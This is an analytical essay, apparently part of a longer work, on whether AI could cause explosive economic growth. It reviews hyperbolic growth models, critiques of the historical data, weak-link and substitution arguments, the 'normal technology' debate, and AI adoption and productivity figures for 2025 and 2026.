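Ideas might still keep speeding up growth after birth rates fall, if richer societies use them to raise incomes instead of population. The economist Michael Kremer described the older process, in which new ideas led to more people, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that go back a million years. He assumed that twice as many people have twice as many useful ideas, so technology improves at twice the percentage rate. He also assumed that, until recently, population always rose to the level that technology could feed. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola.

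Kremer also had some evidence that didn't depend on the curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut some parts of the world off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed faster. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia and then Tasmania. The few people on nearby Flinders Island had died out. Kremer's theory predicts this pattern, but there are only five cases, and the larger regions may simply have had more plants and animals to domesticate.

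In 2020 David Roodman extended this work to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy. He uses a simple example to show how investment in technology can speed up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. People can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from two to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of how much people invested in it, as in the standard growth model of the 1950s, growth would not speed up like this.

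Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his fit, the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. This corresponds to an *r* of 1.55 in the equation for self-improving machines, which is enough for a runaway. Von Foerster's population curve corresponds to an *r* of about 2.

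He also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and simulated 10,000 histories. In some, growth exploded thousands of years early, and in others it had not exploded by the year 5000. Simulations that started from the real economy of 2019 gave a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output shot up and then collapsed.

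Roodman checked the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and seeing whether it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started from 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to the earlier growth. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the results should fall randomly above and below the median simulation. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break from the earlier trend, as Hanson would expect, and recent growth has been too slow for either account.

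The gap has widened since 2019. Roodman's simple curve through the data reaches $500 trillion, in 1990 dollars, in 2037. Output was $74 trillion in 2019 and has grown by about 3% a year since, so it would now have to grow by more than 15% a year to reach that level by 2037.

### Garfinkel's objections

The sharpest criticism of these curves is about the data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

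The evidence that population growth sped up before 1700 depends on the uncertain estimate of world population in AD 1. A widely used set of estimates gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. If population had always grown at the rate implied by the last two figures, there would have been only about 90,000 people in 10,000 BC. There were probably millions, so growth must have sped up. But published estimates for AD 1 range from 170 to 400 million. If the true figure was 300 million, the same calculation gives 4.6 million people in 10,000 BC, close to the estimated 4 million, and there is no sign of acceleration before 1700.

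Garfinkel also ran a regression on the population estimates up to 1700. He found that the growth rate varied with population raised to a power between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, so the data can't rule it out. He gives this result little weight because the data are poor.

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains that survive from each period. Garfinkel thought these data weakly contradicted steady hyperbolic growth, since they show bursts of growth in different regions at different times. But people who start building villages may leave more remains even if their numbers don't change, so the bursts may partly reflect changes in what survived.

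Garfinkel also thinks historians can explain the industrial take-off without assuming that growth had long been accelerating. Potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed the Old World to feed many more people after 1500, a gain that could happen only once. Economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade made British wages unusually high while coal was cheap, which gave British employers an unusual incentive to invent labour-saving machines. In the earlier farming era, much of the growth may have come from clearing land and spreading known crops, and less from new ideas than Kremer supposed. If industry needed a particular combination of circumstances, we can infer little from its rise about when anything similar will happen again.

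A newer fit to the population data also suggests a break. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that the hyperbola with a singularity near 2030 fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000. The curve that fits earlier data rises much more slowly and doesn't reach infinity until 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels, but he dates it to 1693, and coal mattered little to the world economy until the nineteenth century. His new curve for the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science puts the population at about 8.3 billion already, so this curve is probably wrong too.

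### How supporters replied

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted Garfinkel's point that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but argued that this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The much better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, and three separate exponentials fit those centuries badly. A model with more adjustable numbers will also usually fit the past better, whether or not it is true. Hanson reported an average error of 10% for a hyperbola and under 2% for his own models, but his models had many more numbers to adjust.

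Garfinkel answered that an economy changing from farming to industry could easily show several centuries of rising growth rates. He is right about this, so even better statistics for the centuries since 1500 can't settle whether growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years or changed once.

Roodman largely accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rose in exact proportion to output, even though any lasting tendency for larger economies to grow faster would lead to an explosion. He also pointed out that episodic growth wouldn't make the future calmer, because if each new mode is a hundred times as fast as the last, Hanson's next mode could give way to another within days.

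Karnofsky considers the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to continuous acceleration. If they instead showed separate growth modes, he would still conclude that growth might explode this century, but would consider the case somewhat weaker. He calls Hanson's forecast a best guess and sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. He also uses the history to make a more modest argument against the claim that growth has always been steady and that anyone predicting a change needs extraordinary evidence. This argument doesn't depend on whether growth sped up gradually or in two large steps.

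This modest use is the best supported. Today's growth rate is very recent, and forecasting that it will continue for centuries is also an extrapolation. But Roodman's point about episodes holds only if another episode occurs, and two past transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third.

Two transitions are too few to give a reliable estimate of the chance of another. Sevilla and Erdil's rule, used earlier to estimate the chance of a new AI winter, gives very different results depending on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the world economy. Two transitions in two million years give a chance of about 0.015% that another begins in the next century. But by Hanson's figures the economy has doubled about 27 times over that period, and at recent rates it will double about five more times in the next hundred years. Using doublings gives a chance of about 40%.

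If transitions happen because people keep trying new ways of producing things, doublings are the better measure, since people in a larger economy make more attempts. Hanson suggested a version of this. If industry instead depended on British coal and American crops, neither calculation means much. Choosing between these possibilities requires a theory of what makes growth speed up, and people can't get one from the growth figures alone.

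## Whether AI could raise growth on that scale

In Kremer's theory, more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this loop ended in about 1880, when people in the leading economies began having fewer children as they got richer. Growth soon stopped speeding up, and since 1900 income per head in those economies has risen by about 2% a year.

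AI could restore the loop if it did the work that people do, in research as well as in production. A richer economy would build more AI systems, much as richer economies once fed more people, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson calls the possible result explosive growth, meaning growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. At 30%, the world economy would double about every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

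Davidson wanted to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had given about an 80% chance that AI would raise growth to 20–30% a year by 2100. He found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility, but he thought stagnation was plausible too. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while growth in income per head has only held steady. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so will incomes. If this theory is right, it is not safe to assume that 2% growth will continue.

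Few economists seem to have expected explosive growth at the time. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise in the subject at only six out of ten.

### How strong the loop has to be

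In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out when growth would speed up, using Bloom's finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom's data imply that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25% for the American economy as a whole.

Suppose an economy doubles its research effort and its capital, which includes machines, buildings and any AI workers. How much output rises depends on which other inputs stay fixed.

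| Case | Output rises to |
|---|---|
| People do all the labour, and their number stays the same | 1.5 times |
| AI does all the labour | 2.5 times |
| AI does all the labour, but fixed inputs such as land have a weight of 0.32 | 2 times |
| The same, with a weight of 0.5 | 1.8 times |

Growth speeds up if output more than doubles, because the economy can then double again sooner. Output more than doubles in the second row but not in the first, which resembles a rich country today. The third row is the threshold, where output exactly doubles. Its weight of 0.32 means that doubling the fixed inputs alone would raise output by about 25%. Economists usually give land and natural resources in rich countries a much smaller weight. So harder research and scarce land would not be enough to prevent an acceleration if AI could do all the labour.

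Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI could raise growth without any new ideas, because if companies can build AI workers, the workforce can grow as fast as investment allows. They assume that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Matching that computing power would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, growth in their model exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its income, a normal savings rate for a Western country.

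This result is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. In the model, growth falls to a fifth if a worker costs ten times as much. The table applies this relationship to the estimates of the brain's computing power that Moravec and Kurzweil used, treating their units as equivalent.

| Estimate of the brain | Cost per AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 | $1,500 | 150% |
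| Erdil and Besiroglu, 10^15 | $15,000 | 30% |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 | $300,000 | 4%, before replacing worn-out chips |

Cheaper chips would eventually make up for a high estimate. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, the cost in the last row would fall to $15,000 in about eleven years. A more serious problem is that the $15,000 covers only computing and electricity. Nurses and builders also do physical work, so replacing all labour would require cheap, capable robots as well as software.

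Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson tentatively estimates a 30% chance of explosive growth if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. The two estimates differ by more than they appear to, because only the first includes the chance that the automation never happens. If that chance were 20%, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate would imply about a 63% chance of explosive growth once automation had happened.

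They consider nine objections and find none of them decisive. They take regulation seriously, but think that to prevent such growth, it would have to hold back AI worldwide for a long time while the technology got cheaper and the rewards for using it grew.

### The tasks that machines can't do

Many economists doubt that AI would replace all labour, and expect the tasks people still do to limit the gains from automating the others. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this "weak link" production in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. How much it matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Plentiful machines can largely replace scarce people if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, people remain essential and limit total output.

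Suppose machines supply an input *M* with a weight of 0.9, people supply an input *H* with a weight of 0.1, and the elasticity is 0.5. Then

output = 1 ÷ (0.9/*M* + 0.1/*H*)

Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. As *M* grows without limit, 0.9/*M* approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. The table compares this with higher elasticities, keeping the human input at 1.

| Machine input | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
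|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |
| Unlimited | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |

In the first row the three cases are almost the same, so economists can't tell from a small amount of automation how much the weak links will matter later.

The tenfold limit also assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. If everyone moved into the tenth of tasks that machines couldn't do, the human input to those tasks would rise tenfold and the limit would become a hundredfold. The hundredfold figure is optimistic, since a laid-off accountant can't quickly become a surgeon, but some workers would move.

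Even with a tenfold limit, an economy could grow 30% a year for eight years before approaching it, provided that machine output rose about fortyfold in that time. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could cause explosive growth for a while, even if that growth couldn't last. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger against endless acceleration than against a decade of growth that would transform society.

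It also makes the last few tasks very important. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. Automation approaches completion, but growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of income in the long run. The same weak links can prevent a growth explosion when machines automate research. If the elasticity is below one, growth explodes only if machines can do every task, while at exactly one, automating enough of them is sufficient.

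People may keep doing some tasks because customers prefer it. Machines can already pour coffee, but people still pay baristas. Erdil and Besiroglu think those who raise such objections often underestimate AI that could do nearly any job flexibly. They may be right about most goods, but better machines wouldn't give customers the human company some of them want.

Weak links also change what people spend money on. When machines make televisions cheaply, televisions take up a smaller share of household budgets, while child care, which is hard to automate, takes up a larger one. This shift, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, slows average growth because slow-growing services become a larger part of the economy. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if average growth is slow. Farming, for example, became so productive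 that it now employs only a small share of workers in rich countries, and this transformed how people lived. AI could therefore be a discontinuity for society without causing a jump in the growth rate.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs that machines are already replacing labour on the scale needed for a singularity, which he defines as economic growth above 20% a year. In one of his simulations, labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though capital ends up with nearly all the income, because total income grows so much.

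He then listed the signs that the American economy should show if it were on this path.

| Sign | Result, with data to about 2015 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: close to one |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No: about 1% a year since 2000, well below its 1950s peak |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, weakly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
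| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, weakly |
| Hidden gains from computers appear in other industries | No |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth takes off once capital's share of income passes 80%. That share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would pass 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The information-technology trend would take more than a century.

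He also found that consumer spending across 89 categories has shifted slightly since 1929 towards goods whose prices were falling more slowly, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. This shift reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so weak links have done little to slow growth so far.

Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, treats four of the six signs as evidence against the model, though Nordhaus called one of those four ambiguous. But the tests are designed to detect a gradual build-up, so they would give little warning if AI quickly became able to do most jobs. An elasticity estimated from past technologies, such as looms and spreadsheets, can't show how well a much more capable machine would replace people.

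Nordhaus gives an example of how abruptly that could change. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, each pilot's productivity doubles. If it needs none, the number of pilots no longer limits how many aircraft can fly. A test based on the change from two pilots to one would badly underestimate the effect of going from one to none.

### Whether the results depend on exact numbers

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth considerably, but he thinks the forecasts of explosive growth are unreliable. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argues that a tiny change in one number completely changes the results of the models behind them. If doubling all the inputs that can grow makes output slightly less than double, growth eventually fades. If output exactly doubles, growth is steady, and if it slightly more than doubles,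 output accelerates towards infinity.

This objection is stronger against models of steady growth, which require that number to have one exact value, than against models of explosive growth, which only require it to be above the threshold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's main case, it is well above. Growth just above the threshold would also take a long time to look different from growth just below it, as with the self-improving machines for which *r* was 0.9 or 1.1.

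Hammond's better point is that Bloom estimated the 25% figure for doubling research effort from a period in which effort doubled only a few times. The American economy has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant. Explosive growth would require many more doublings in quick succession, and nobody has data on what research effort a thousand times larger would achieve. Hammond expects each doubling to achieve less unless there is a major technological breakthrough.

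He also doubts that gains in one industry add up across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits may keep getting better at making pizza, but customers will eventually want hamburgers, and better ideas for making pizza may not help with those. This argument works well against a narrow technology but is weaker against an AI that can switch its research from one industry to another.

Hammond's objection about consumers is less convincing. He argues that output can't grow much faster than what people want to consume, because they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. But gross world product also counts investment, and governments or companies might want far more power stations, laboratories and spacecraft even if consumers didn't want more goods. Hammond replies that such spending would do little for ordinary people's lives, and he may be right. In that case the economy could meet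 Davidson's definition of explosive growth while living standards rose much more slowly.

Hammond expects a series of S-shaped bursts that together make growth faster for a while. He struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting, partly because present-day laws and institutions couldn't cope with it. China grew about 10% a year for long periods, but it was copying methods that richer countries had already developed.

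### Several feedback loops at once

Most of these models treat technology as a single quantity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research fields, where progress in one field can make research in others more productive. It adds an economic feedback loop, where higher output pays for more research, and derives a condition for when the technological and economic feedback together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

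A simplified example shows why the network matters. Suppose a 10% improvement in software speeds up software research enough to produce a further 6% improvement. That leads to another 3.6%, and so on, so the improvements fade out after adding up to about 25%. Now suppose each improvement in software also produces a gain half as large in chip design, and that improvements in chip design feed back into chip design and software at the same rates. If both fields improve by 10%, each then gains 6% from its own progress and 5% from the other's, for a total of 11%. The next improvement is about 12%, and growth keeps speeding up, whereas the improvements in either field alone would fade out.

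According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition for explosive growth is that each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. High returns at one company don't meet this condition, because it must hold across the whole economy and keep holding as spending on AI rises.

Under the model, the weakness of a single loop is a weaker reason to dismiss explosive growth. AI research done by AI still seemed too weak a loop on 2026 estimates. But extra loops add more numbers to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring this condition in practice to future work. The links between fields are especially uncertain, because better software may do little to speed up the building of a chip factory.

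### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Based on how people adopted earlier technologies, they expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. They don't think those effects will be small, since electricity changed almost everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Methods can improve within months, but each later stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A hospital, for example, has to find out whether a system works on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, which turned out to miss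 two-thirds of cases.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first public power stations. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but this often required a new building.

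Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that user counts overstate adoption. About 40% of American adults said in 2024 that they used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. They added that AI companies could automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. By the time slower organisations had adapted to today's systems, the technology might be far more capable.

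The comparison with electricity also works best if AI remains a tool. Factory owners had to redesign the work around electric motors. An AI system that could learn a job as a new employee does would fit into the existing organisation, and could help to redesign it. Law, liability and distrust would still slow its adoption. An employer can dismiss or sue a person who makes a serious mistake, but those remedies don't work on software.

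The two groups later found that they disagreed less than their titles suggested. In a joint article for *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something much stronger arrived, and that a machine able to do almost everything people can would not be normal if it came soon. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a machine is coming soon.

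Some economists have become more open to rapid change since the survey Davidson cited. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution, and in far less time. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, also helped develop the 2026 growth model. He said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers "each gave societies decades to adapt" and that AI might allow only a few years.

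People can sign a statement that something could happen without thinking it likely. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks AI was likely to affect by the savings on each. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of a tool, but it leaves out feedback loops and work that nobody could do before.

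### Adoption, productivity and growth in 2025 and 2026

American firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Earlier figures of around 10% came from a narrower question and aren't comparable. If the share kept rising by six points a year, it would reach 80% in about ten years, or about seven if it followed a logistic curve. Either would be much faster than factory electrification. But the survey counts a firm as an adopter even if it uses a chatbot for only one task, and factories took years to make good use of electric motors after installing them.

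Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit had stayed at 37%.

There is a similar gap in programming, probably the work AI has affected most. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

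In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, coding would need a weight of about 0.36 for 2.8 times as much coding to produce 1.3 times as many releases. Unlimited coding would then raise releases by at most 56%, unless AI also helped to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. This is only an illustration, because the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range. It also assumes that the other steps stay as they are, though AI agents are beginning to do some of them. The missing downloads may reflect a different limit, since people have only so much use for new software.

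Measured growth in 2025 was close to recent trends, at about 2% in America and a little over 3% worldwide. Spending on data centres accounted for part of the American growth, and building them adds to growth whether or not they turn out to be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these figures, but they are also consistent with the early years of explosive growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of roughly $105 billion a year by August 2026, about 0.1% of world output. Suppose an AI sector of that size doubles every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%.

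| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 7.9% |
| 9 | 19% |
| 10 | 30% |

For the first three years, nobody could distinguish this from ordinary variation in growth. If AI levelled off in year four, growth up to then would look much the same, and AI would turn out to be a large but normal industry. The table assumes the explosion, so it is not evidence that it would happen. Ten doublings in a row would require more electricity, chips and customers than any industry has had to find so quickly.

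Slow growth now is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s, though it is good evidence against predictions of explosive growth by 2026. The gap between code written and software released may give an earlier indication than national statistics. If AI remains a tool, people will probably continue to slow the later steps, and releases will probably still lag far behind code. If AI is starting to replace whole teams, the gap will probably narrow, first in software and then in work that is harder to check.
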